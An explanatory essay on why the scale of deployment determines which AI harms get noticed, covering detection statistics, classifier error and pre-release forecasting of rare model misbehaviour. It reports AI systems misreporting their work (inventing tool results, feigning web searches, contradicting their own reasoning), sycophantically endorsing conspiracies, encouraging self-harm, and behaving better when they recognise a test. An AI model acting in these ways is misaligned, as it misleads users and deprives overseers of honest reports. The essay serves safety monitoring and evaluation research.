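# How scale decides which AI harms are noticed

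## Three ways an AI harm can go unseen

An AI system can harm people without anyone noticing, often because no one sees enough cases to recognise the harm. Some harms occur once in many thousands of uses. Others slightly raise the rate of a problem that also has other causes, or affect a group too small to noticeably change an average. An organisation with many users may collect enough cases to recognise such a harm. A smaller organisation using the same system may never do so, although the people it serves face the same risk.

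Suppose a language model, asked about the dose of a medicine, gives a dose ten times too high once in every 100,000 answers. A chat service with 300 million users runs on this model, and each user asks one such question a year. The service gives about 3,000 wrong doses a year, or eight a day. Some of those users complain, a few post screenshots, and an engineer who searches the logs can find many examples. A clinic with 4,000 patients uses the same model to draft medication instructions once a year for each patient. It can expect one wrong dose in 25 years. If a nurse catches it, it looks like a slip, because the clinic has no second case to compare it with.

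But 5,000 such clinics, with 20 million patients in total, would produce about 200 wrong doses a year, nearly all in different clinics. This scale is realistic. In 2026, OpenAI said its models reached more than a billion active users and more than two million businesses, according to CTV News.

A provider is an organisation that develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others. A deployer is an organisation, such as a clinic, school or bank, that uses an AI system. One company can be both. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, runs it and offers the chat application. OpenAI is only the provider when another firm builds the same model into its own product.

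Exposure is the number of occasions on which a harm could have occurred, such as conversations, decisions or patients. It is the denominator of a rate, and without it a count of harms is hard to interpret. If the chat service doubles its users, the number of wrong doses it gives will double too, even though the model is no worse. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on separating exposure from the rate of harm. Its worked example measures how often chatbots encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, and counts as exposure only the conversations in which a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Dividing by all conversations, including those about recipes and homework, would give a far smaller rate for the same harm.

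Overcounting users makes any harm measured per user look rarer than it is. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users may count the same person more than once, through separate accounts, devices or browser cookies.

The baseline rate is how often the bad outcome would occur without the AI fault. Before they had software, doctors missed diagnoses and banks turned away sound borrowers. Once a system is in use, nobody can observe the baseline directly, because there is no way to see how the same patients would have fared without it. Analysts have to estimate it from earlier years or from similar places that don't use the system. For some harms, such as a chatbot urging someone to hurt themselves, the baseline is practically zero because the harm requires the AI.

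### Rare events, small effects and small groups

A rare-event harm is one that an observer can recognise in a single case but that occurs in very few uses. For example, a chatbot might encourage self-harm once in several million conversations. Anyone who reads the transcript sees what went wrong without statistics, but the system must hold enough conversations for the event to happen at all, and then someone must look at the right one. At the scale of a popular chatbot, such events do happen. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that even a fairly small probability of a made-up answer can affect thousands of people when a service has millions of users a month.

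A small-effect harm is a slight rise in an outcome that also has other causes. For example, doctors might miss 50 cancers in every 1,000 when they read scans alone, and 55 when they use an AI tool meant to help them. A reviewer who opens all 55 files cannot pick out the extra five. In some files, the log may show that the tool marked the scan as clear and the doctor agreed. This suggests that the tool contributed, but doctors working alone missed 50, so many of these cancers would have been missed anyway. Paeth and colleagues observe that an AI system caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened otherwise, which may be impossible to determine for a single event.

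Comparing the rates of missed cancers with and without the tool, among otherwise similar patients, would reveal the effect. The comparison needs many patients, and even more if the rise in missed cancers is small. Ideally, patients would be chosen at random to have their scans go through the tool. Otherwise, a new scanner or an older group of patients could change the rate as much as the tool does.

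A small-group harm affects a group, or a single deployment, that accounts for few cases, though the harm may be common within it. Imagine a hospital phone line whose speech recognition fails in one of every four calls from speakers of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. If one caller in 2,000 speaks Tigrinya, the fault adds roughly one failed call in 8,000 to the total. The overall failure rate rises from 3.00 per cent to 3.01, and nobody investigates so small a change. The fault would be easy to find by calculating a separate failure rate for Tigrinya calls or having a Tigrinya speaker listen to a dozen of them. But somebody has to think of looking there, and the system has to record the caller's language. There also have to be enough calls to check, and a hospital that takes 4,000 calls a year gets only two in Tigrinya.

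The categories overlap, since a chatbot might encourage self-harm very rarely and only in one language. They also depend on what data the observer has. Someone with the transcript of the self-harm conversation sees a rare event, while a health official with only death records sees at most a small effect, a tiny rise in suicides, which have many other causes.

### One clear case, or a difference between rates

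In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with whatever they believed. It endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the fault was easier to notice because it seemed to affect everyone and a single screenshot could show it. Likes and reposts then gave a rough count of how many people had experienced the same problem.

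They compare this with Reddit accounts from about the same time, in which people described severe mental-health crises that had built up over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. The company took no comparable public action in response to those accounts at the time. Dai and colleagues suspect this was partly because each account read as an individual story. They grant that the problem was probably also harder to fix than a bad update, which seems at least as good an explanation.

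Other faults can be seen only by comparing rates. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One mention is not evidence of a fault, because a human writer might have made it too. But after the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. OpenAI could measure the rise because it had traffic from before and after the launch, and it measured this word because a safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and asked colleagues to include them in a check. A later breakdown by user setting showed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions.

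A model's use of the word "goblin" is easy to detect because searching its output finds every instance. Searching a scan tool's log can't identify missed cancers, because the log reads "no abnormality" both when the tool misses a cancer and when the patient is well. The cancer is recorded months later in another file, if at all.

Many harms fall somewhere in between. Dai and colleagues give the example of an AI scribe, software that writes up medical consultations, which tends to make errors when a patient must take a medicine on a schedule. The doctor who was in the room can spot each mistake, but the pattern becomes clear only when someone collects the mistakes. Another of their examples, a bank's discriminatory lending algorithm, is even harder to detect from a single case. A refused applicant gets a letter that looks like every other refusal, and the discrimination appears only when someone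 compares refusal rates for Black applicants in good financial health with those for similar applicants of other races.

### Who sees what

Stein and colleagues sort the information that could reveal a harm into three kinds: how companies build a model into products, how people use those products, and what happens to people as a result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same division. Different parties tend to hold different kinds of information, which matters more for some harms than for others.

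A provider that runs its own chat service can search millions of conversations for a tenfold dosing error or a dangerous sentence. But the record stops when the user closes the window, so it seldom shows whether the user took the dose. The provider sees less when other firms deploy its model. A firm that builds an application collects its users' data, and the company whose servers run the model also processes it, but Stein and colleagues note that users and application developers often expect privacy from that company. The company may still analyse the data in anonymised form. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards agency NIST, reports that privacy commitments to business customers can block sharing, and that developers may not know how people use a model unless a deployer tells them. With an open-weight model,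 which anyone can download and run on their own machines, the provider may see no traffic at all.

The deployer sees outcomes, so a clinic knows which patients came back ill and a bank knows which borrowers defaulted. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) has developers watch for drift, a gradual change in how the system behaves, while the organisations that adopt a professional tool watch its safety in clinical work. This division suits the data each side has, but it leaves the adopting organisations, which see fewer cases than the developer, responsible for detecting a small rise in missed diagnoses. The paper warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations.

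Even a deployer has an incomplete view of outcomes. Rao and colleagues point out that the correct answers needed to check a system often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never arrive. They also describe organisations whose staff have access to approved AI tools but use other AI services through personal accounts. A hospital whose staff do this does not know how exposed it is to AI harms.

The affected person sees only their own case, and may not know that AI was involved. A missed tumour looks the same to the patient whether a doctor or a program missed it. Even a patient who knows about the program cannot tell bad luck from a fault that affects other patients too.

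Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single party can see every possible sign of harm. Some harms, especially diffuse ones, may escape both provider and deployer, and detection then depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Relying on those reports is reasonable for rare events but much less so for small effects, because the five extra patients in each thousand have no more reason to report anything than the other fifty. Their reports could still help if someone counted them and compared the count with exposure and a baseline rate, but the patients have neither figure. Paeth and colleagues, who decide what enters a public database, rank harms that nobody can observe in an individual among the most pressing and most difficult to identify.

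An absence of reports is no easier to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as an absence of harm among the basic problems with incident counts. After ten years, for example, the clinic will most likely have no wrong dose on file, whether its model is sound or has a fault that surfaces there once in 25 years.

It is also unsettled what the clinics should report when the fault does surface. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count a harm that one model causes across many separate deployments. An incident report records one harmful event or near miss involving an AI system. If each of the 200 or so clinics that meet a wrong dose in a given year filed a report, a reader could count 200 incidents or a single one. But each clinic has little reason to file, because it has only one case and a plausible local explanation for it.

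## How many cases it takes to detect a harm

### Seeing a rare event at all

The clinic in the dosing example uses its model 4,000 times a year, and the model gives a tenfold overdose once in every 100,000 answers. Write p for the chance of harm in one use. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent uses all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful case is therefore

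1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI system gives a wrong dose in 1 of every 100,000 uses on average, a deployment of 2,000 uses has a 98 per cent chance of producing no wrong doses. Over a million uses, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000, so at least one wrong dose is almost certain.

After ten years the clinic has received 40,000 answers, and there is a 67 per cent chance that none of them contained a wrong dose. Even after 25 years, when the expected number of wrong doses reaches one, the chance of having had none is 37 per cent. A single case would look like a one-off mistake, and the chance of two or more in the first ten years is only 6 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one case, the clinic would need about 300,000 answers, or 75 years of use. For the same chance of at least two, it would need about 474,000 answers.

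The same formula also gives the highest harm rate that remains plausible after n uses without harm. A rate becomes hard to believe if it would leave less than a 5 per cent chance of such a record, so the borderline rate p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, to two decimals. Because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, the borderline rate is about 3/n. Under this "rule of three", rates up to about 3/n remain plausible at 95 per cent confidence after n uses without a case. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who report operations without complications.

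Ten years without a recorded case at the clinic rules out only rates above 3 in 40,000, or about 1 in 13,300. A fault seven times as common as the real one would still be compatible with the record. The rule also assumes that staff would have noticed every case. If they catch only half of the wrong doses, the limit doubles to 6/n. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking any report of "no serious adverse effects" for how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long.

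A drug trial with 300 patients and no case of some reaction gives a limit of 1 in 100 whether the reaction affects one patient in 500 or one in a million, so the limit is not an estimate of the rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance uses the rule to assign frequencies to some reactions that appear only after a drug is on the market, which can make these reactions look more common than they are.

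In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. One benchmark, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that gives no harmful answers on it may still have a harm rate of up to 1 in 174, and a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would get a clean result 59 per cent of the time. But a clean result is good evidence against common faults, since a model with a rate of 1 in 100 would pass all 520 prompts only 0.5 per cent of the time. A behaviour much rarer than 1 in n, where n is the number of prompts, will probably stay unknown until release.

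These limits apply only to prompts like those tested. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be closer to what deliberate attackers type.

### Detecting a rise over a baseline

Detecting a harm with a small effect requires comparing two rates, both of which vary by chance. Suppose a complication affects 1 patient in 1,000, and an AI tool doubles that rate. A hospital that follows 5,000 patients with the tool and 5,000 without it can expect about ten complications in the first group and five in the second. But if the tool were harmless and each group could expect five, chance would still produce a gap of five or more, in either direction, about 15 per cent of the time, so ten against five is weak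 evidence of harm.

A statistical test checks whether the observed gap exceeds a threshold. By convention, analysts set the threshold so that a harmless tool would exceed it only 5 per cent of the time, counting gaps in both directions (a two-sided test). Statistical power is the probability that a real effect of a given size will produce a gap above the threshold, and analysts usually aim for 80 per cent.

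The calculation measures the gap in standard errors, a standard error being the typical size of the chance variation in the gap. For two groups of n people with rates p₁ and p₂, it is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent puts the bar at 1.96 standard errors. For an 80 per cent chance of clearing it, the true gap must lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond. Setting the true gap equal to 2.802 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of people in each group:

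n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The first factor is about 7.85. For a doubling from 1 to 2 per 1,000, the bracket is 0.002995 and the squared gap is 0.000001, so each group needs about 23,500 people. Counting cases confirms this. In groups of that size, the expected numbers of complications are 23.5 and 47, a gap of 23.5. The standard error of the gap is roughly the square root of the total number of cases, √70.5 or 8.4, so the gap is 2.8 standard errors.

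| Rate without the fault | Rate with the fault | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per 1,000 | 100 per 1,000 | 430 |
| 50 per 1,000 | 55 per 1,000 | 31,200 |
| 1 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 per 1,000 | 1.1 per 1,000 | 1.65 million |
| 1 per 100,000 | 2 per 100,000 | 2.35 million |

Detecting a given percentage rise in a rare outcome takes about 100 times as many people if the baseline rate is 100 times lower. The size of the rise matters even more, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates. Cutting the rise from 100 per cent to 10 per cent multiplies the required sample by 70. Yet a 10 per cent rise can harm many people. Across the 20 million patients of the 5,000 clinics in the earlier example, one extra complication per 10,000 patients would harm 2,000 people.

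The second row of the table covers the scan tool from the previous section. The 31,200 people in each group must all have cancer, because the tool can only miss a cancer in someone who has one. If one scanned patient in 100 has cancer, each group needs about 3.1 million scans.

The same arithmetic applies when developers use safety benchmarks to compare two models. Kaur calculates that showing a fall in harmful answers from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent takes 4,670 prompts per model, which matches the formula. The eight test suites in the analysis had between 250 and 2,100 prompts, which gave them 15 to 59 per cent power to detect that improvement, even with a more lenient one-sided test. Four of the eight had enough prompts to detect a fall from 8 per cent to 4 per cent.

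A test with low power also tends to exaggerate the effects it does find. The hospital with 5,000 patients per group has only about a 25 per cent chance of detecting the doubling. If the group without the tool had five complications, the other group would need at least 14 for the difference to be statistically significant, so a detected doubling would look like nearly a tripling. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) cites an estimate, from an analysis of 23,551 medical trials, that commonly reported significant results exaggerate the effect on average.

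More data reduces chance error but not bias. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes that monitoring consist of formal tests comparing data from before and after deployment. But if patients in the later period are slightly older and would have had 10 per cent more complications anyway, a comparison of 1.65 million people per period would detect that increase just as reliably as an equal increase caused by a fault in the tool.

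### When the detector makes mistakes

The calculations so far depend on someone labeling every case correctly. When there are millions of conversations, a program called a classifier usually screens them first and flags the ones it rates as harmful. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it does not flag.

Suppose a classifier has 99 per cent sensitivity and 99.9 per cent specificity, and the behaviour it looks for occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000. In 10 million conversations there are 100 real cases, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other conversations, or about 10,000, so only about 1 per cent of the flagged conversations are real cases. An analyst who took the share of flagged conversations as the rate of harm would report about 1 in 990, roughly 100 times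 the true rate.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses a language model to label samples of what users saw. It points out that for rare content the false-positive rate matters far more than missed cases. If 0.1 per cent of views violate a policy and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, about half of its positives are false. Low sensitivity has the opposite effect and makes a harm look rarer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns in AI agents that handled transactions. With such a judge, a flagged rate near zero indicates very little about the true rate.

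A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, subtracts the expected false alarms and then allows for missed cases:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the flagged rate is 0.00100989, and the formula returns exactly 1 in 100,000. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate the sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the model have labelled, and include the uncertainty of those estimates in the final confidence interval.

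For very rare harms, though, that uncertainty can be larger than the rate being estimated. If the classifier's real specificity is 99.89 per cent and the analyst enters 99.90, the corrected rate is 11 times too high. If the real figure is 99.91, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction for a much more common outcome, sets such results to zero. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 1 in 100,000 would take nearly 40 million human-labelled harmless conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when the classifier is poor, because the denominator approaches zero.

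Human review of the alarms works better here. At a minute each, reviewers can read all 10,099 flagged conversations in about 170 hours and pick out the 99 real cases. The count of confirmed harms is a lower limit on the total. The number of cases the classifier missed remains unknown, because finding them would mean searching almost 10 million unflagged conversations. Pinterest reduces the labelling work by sampling heavily from content with high risk scores and weighting the results to undo the imbalance. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violating items in its samples by a factor of 6 to 11. When the measured rate jumps, the company labels the same items again and has experts check the positives that most affect the estimate before it accepts the rise as real.

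### Repeated messages, many tests and many looks

A million messages do not amount to a million independent observations if the same people wrote many of them. Someone whose way of describing symptoms confuses the model will probably confuse it again tomorrow. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of messages per user, and ρ measures how alike one user's messages are, from 0 (no more alike than messages from different users) to 1 (identical outcomes). The effective sample size is the number of messages divided by the design effect. A million messages from 40,000 users, with 25 messages each and ρ at 0.1, have a design effect of 3.4 and give as much information as about 294,000 independent messages. If ρ is 1, they give only as much as 40,000, one for each user.

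Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. The company tested 328 prompts and found four that drew at least one answer more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted harmful prompts rather than harmful answers. Those four prompts could have produced from 4 to 20 harmful answers, so the rate per answer, which is what matters to users, is between 0.24 and 1.2 per cent.

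Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps because it averages out the randomness in its answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example from earlier work in which sampling more answers per question reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 per cent. But repetition cannot average out the differences between questions, and a hospital cannot rerun a patient's treatment to get a more precise estimate.

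False alarms become more likely when a monitoring team tests for many harms. Patra and Jha give the example of 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each must meet a threshold of 0.25 per cent. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 per 1,000 then requires a sample of about 44,700 per group instead of 23,500. A less strict method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the findings. This method seems a better fit for a team that will investigate every alarm anyway. Breaking results down by group adds tests and shrinks each sample. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) show in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that some groups are too small for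 any disparity to reach significance.

Checking the same comparison repeatedly has a similar effect, because each look is another chance for random variation to produce a significant gap. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, a researcher checked accumulating data up to 100 times and stopped at the first significant result. Although there was no real effect, 37.6 per cent of the simulated studies produced a significant result. Researchers running clinical trials avoid this by planning their looks in advance and using a stricter significance threshold for the early ones. For example, a trial with one look halfway and one at the end can keep its overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent by using thresholds of about 0.5 per cent for the first look and 4.8 per cent for the second.

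A deployed system has no planned end, so its monitors need a test that stays valid however often they look at the data. Tests built on e-values do, and Patra and Jha explain them as bets. Suppose an observer starts with a stake of 1 and bets that an AI tool has doubled a complication rate of 1 in 1,000. Each patient with a complication doubles the stake, and each patient without one shrinks it by about 0.1 per cent. If the tool is harmless, gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the observer checks. If the rate really has doubled, the stake reaches 20 in fewer than 10,000 patients on average. In the simulation with 100 looks, a test of this kind gave false alarms in 2.2 per cent of studies. Such a test has somewhat less power than the best test for a sample size fixed in advance.

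The bet is fair only if the baseline is right. If this hospital's patients have 1.5 complications per 1,000 for reasons unrelated to the tool, the stake drifts upwards and eventually reaches 20 even though the tool is harmless. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports this sort of failure on real streams of forecasts that violated the tests' assumptions. Detectors from this family raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tried. The paper recommends publishing how often a test raises an alarm on clean data. E-values also do not remove the problem of testing many harms at once, as *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out, so a team that watches 20 harms continuously still needs to correct for testing all 20.

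### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. A trial that small had a 5 per cent chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile, if it existed. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

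The hospital with 5,000 patients per group could make the same mistake even if each group had five complications. The 95 per cent confidence interval would still extend to about 1.2 extra complications per 1,000 patients, which is more than a doubling. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends an equivalence test to show that an effect is negligible. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything that large. This can take as much data as finding a harm. If the tool is harmless, a one-sided test with 80 per cent power needs about 1.2 million people per group to rule out a 10 per cent rise from 1 per 1,000.

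A monitor without that much data can at least state the minimum detectable effect, by solving the sample-size formula for the gap instead of for n. Pinterest calculates it for each policy area. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the company can typically detect weekly changes of 5 to 6.5 per cent of the average rate, and it alerts staff when a change exceeds the threshold for that policy. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of how much AI judges' verdicts depend on the wording of their instructions, reports that in one of its four tasks, 13 of 20 comparisons were too small to detect an effect of the size they reported.

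For the hospital, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 2.7 extra complications per 1,000 patients at 80 per cent power. The hospital could truthfully report that it found no significant difference, and that its test had more than a one-in-five chance of missing a rise from 1 per 1,000 to anything below 3.7.

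## Forecasting rare behaviour before release

A fault too rare to show up in a developer's tests may still occur every day once a popular service uses the model. Researchers have tried to predict such faults by extrapolating from the riskiest test questions, by replaying real conversations with the unreleased model, and by making failures artificially common and then correcting for it. These methods work only for harms that a person or a grading program can recognise in a single answer, so they would not show, for example, that a scan tool had raised missed cancers from 50 to 55 per 1,000.

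### Extrapolating from the riskiest questions

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a question asked 1,000 times can get 999 refusals and one dangerous answer. A test that asks each question once will probably record this one as safe, just as it would a question with a risk of one in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure these small risks and use them to forecast failures among up to 1,000 times as many questions as they tested.

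They call the chance that one answer to a given question shows the harmful behaviour the question's elicitation probability. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n questions. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of the n questions once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. The aggregate risk can be high even if no single question is very risky. For 100,000 questions, each with an elicitation probability of 1 in 20,000, the aggregate risk is 99.3 per cent.

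To forecast the worst-query risk, the method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest values thin out in one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, after converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Let S(ψ) be the share of questions that score above ψ. In a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line as the score rises:

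ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. The researchers take the ten highest scores in the test and fit the line to them by least squares. In a test of 1,000 questions, these ten cover shares from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 1,000. Extending the line gives the score Q that only 1 question in n would exceed, which serves as the forecast for the riskiest of n questions:

ln(1/n) = aQ + b

−ln n = aQ + b

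Q = −(ln n + b)/a

The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q)). The paper gives the last line as −(ln n − b)/a, which does not follow from the line before it.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test questions has an elicitation probability of 1 per cent, the tenth riskiest has 0.1 per cent, and all ten scores lie on a line. Then a is −5.68 and b is −15.58. The forecast for the riskiest question is 4.6 per cent among 10,000 questions and 13 per cent among 100,000. The printed formula, with its wrong sign, would give 99 per cent for 100,000. An error that large would show up in the paper's results, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

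To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They fitted the line to samples of 100 to 1,000 questions and forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other questions. They mostly measured the probability that the model would give one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating any answers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all from 2024 and now several generations old.

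Forecasts of worst-query risk made by fitting a line to the top ten scores were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The bell curve forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the line forecasts. This difference may matter more than the average error, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

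A factor of 50 is still a large error, though a few very bad misses raise the average. Jones and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the tail forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 test questions were somewhat better, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve.

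The probability of one fixed sentence understates the danger, because a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest question would produce an answer containing the keyword more than half the time.

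The method assumes that test and deployment questions come from the same distribution, which was true in these experiments because the researchers drew both from the same batch. But real users change their habits when a product gains a feature, and attackers change their questions when the old ones fail. Even without such changes, the sample may miss the part of the tail that matters. If one question in 50,000 belongs to some unusually dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 questions will probably contain none, and a line fitted to ordinary questions gives no information about it. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of questions but did not test it at that scale.

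### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI described a way to use its large supply of real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. A grading model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After the release, the team grades real replies in the same way and compares the rates with those from the simulation.

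The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 series models, held from August 2025 to March 2026 by users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and false claims to have finished a task.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4 per cent it labelled as tests among real ones. For conventional test sets, the figure was at least 98.9 per cent.

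The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user prompts that had drawn bad answers from earlier models. Across three releases, the rate of a comparable misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts in seven (54 per cent). Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the team fixed its forecasts before seeing the outcomes. Three of the six cases that the challenging prompts missed concern extremist content. The prompts produced no extremist answers from any of the models, so they provided no prediction for those cases.

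A harder test is whether simulation beats the simple forecast that each rate will stay where it was under the previous model. The team had registered the hypothesis that it would do so for GPT-5.4, but the data did not support this (p = 0.66). Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average error on the registered measure was slightly higher. Eleven misbehaviours had rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and simulation was closer for eight of them. This result is encouraging, but a developer learns which rates have changed only after the release, so it cannot know in advance when to prefer simulation.

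The table shows five of the 20 forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
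| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false reports about tools would triple. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The rate tripled from its GPT-5.2 level, but the simulation had predicted a fall, so using the GPT-5.2 rate as the forecast would have been much more accurate.

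Chance cannot explain this miss. The forecast came from about 200,000 conversations, in which a rate of 35.2 would have produced about 70 cases instead of three or four. Changes in what users asked explain little of it either. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to separate the effect of those changes from the effect of differences between the simulated and real environments, and found that the environment differences caused the largest errors. Without them, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that its software for generating replies differed from the live service's, and has since changed that software.

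According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But occasional large errors make any single alarming or reassuring forecast hard to trust.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model should not delete real files or send real messages during a test. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses and gave it access to the code and to records of earlier tool calls. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance.

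The method also regenerates only one reply per conversation. It can replay a long conversation up to its last message, but it does not show how a user would have responded to the new model over the following weeks. In preliminary tests, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those tests covered the rates of tracked misbehaviours, not crises like those people described on Reddit after weeks of talking to ChatGPT.

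### What a clean audit rules out

After GPT-5.4's release, an automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. The researchers had worked out how common such a behaviour could be without the audit detecting it.

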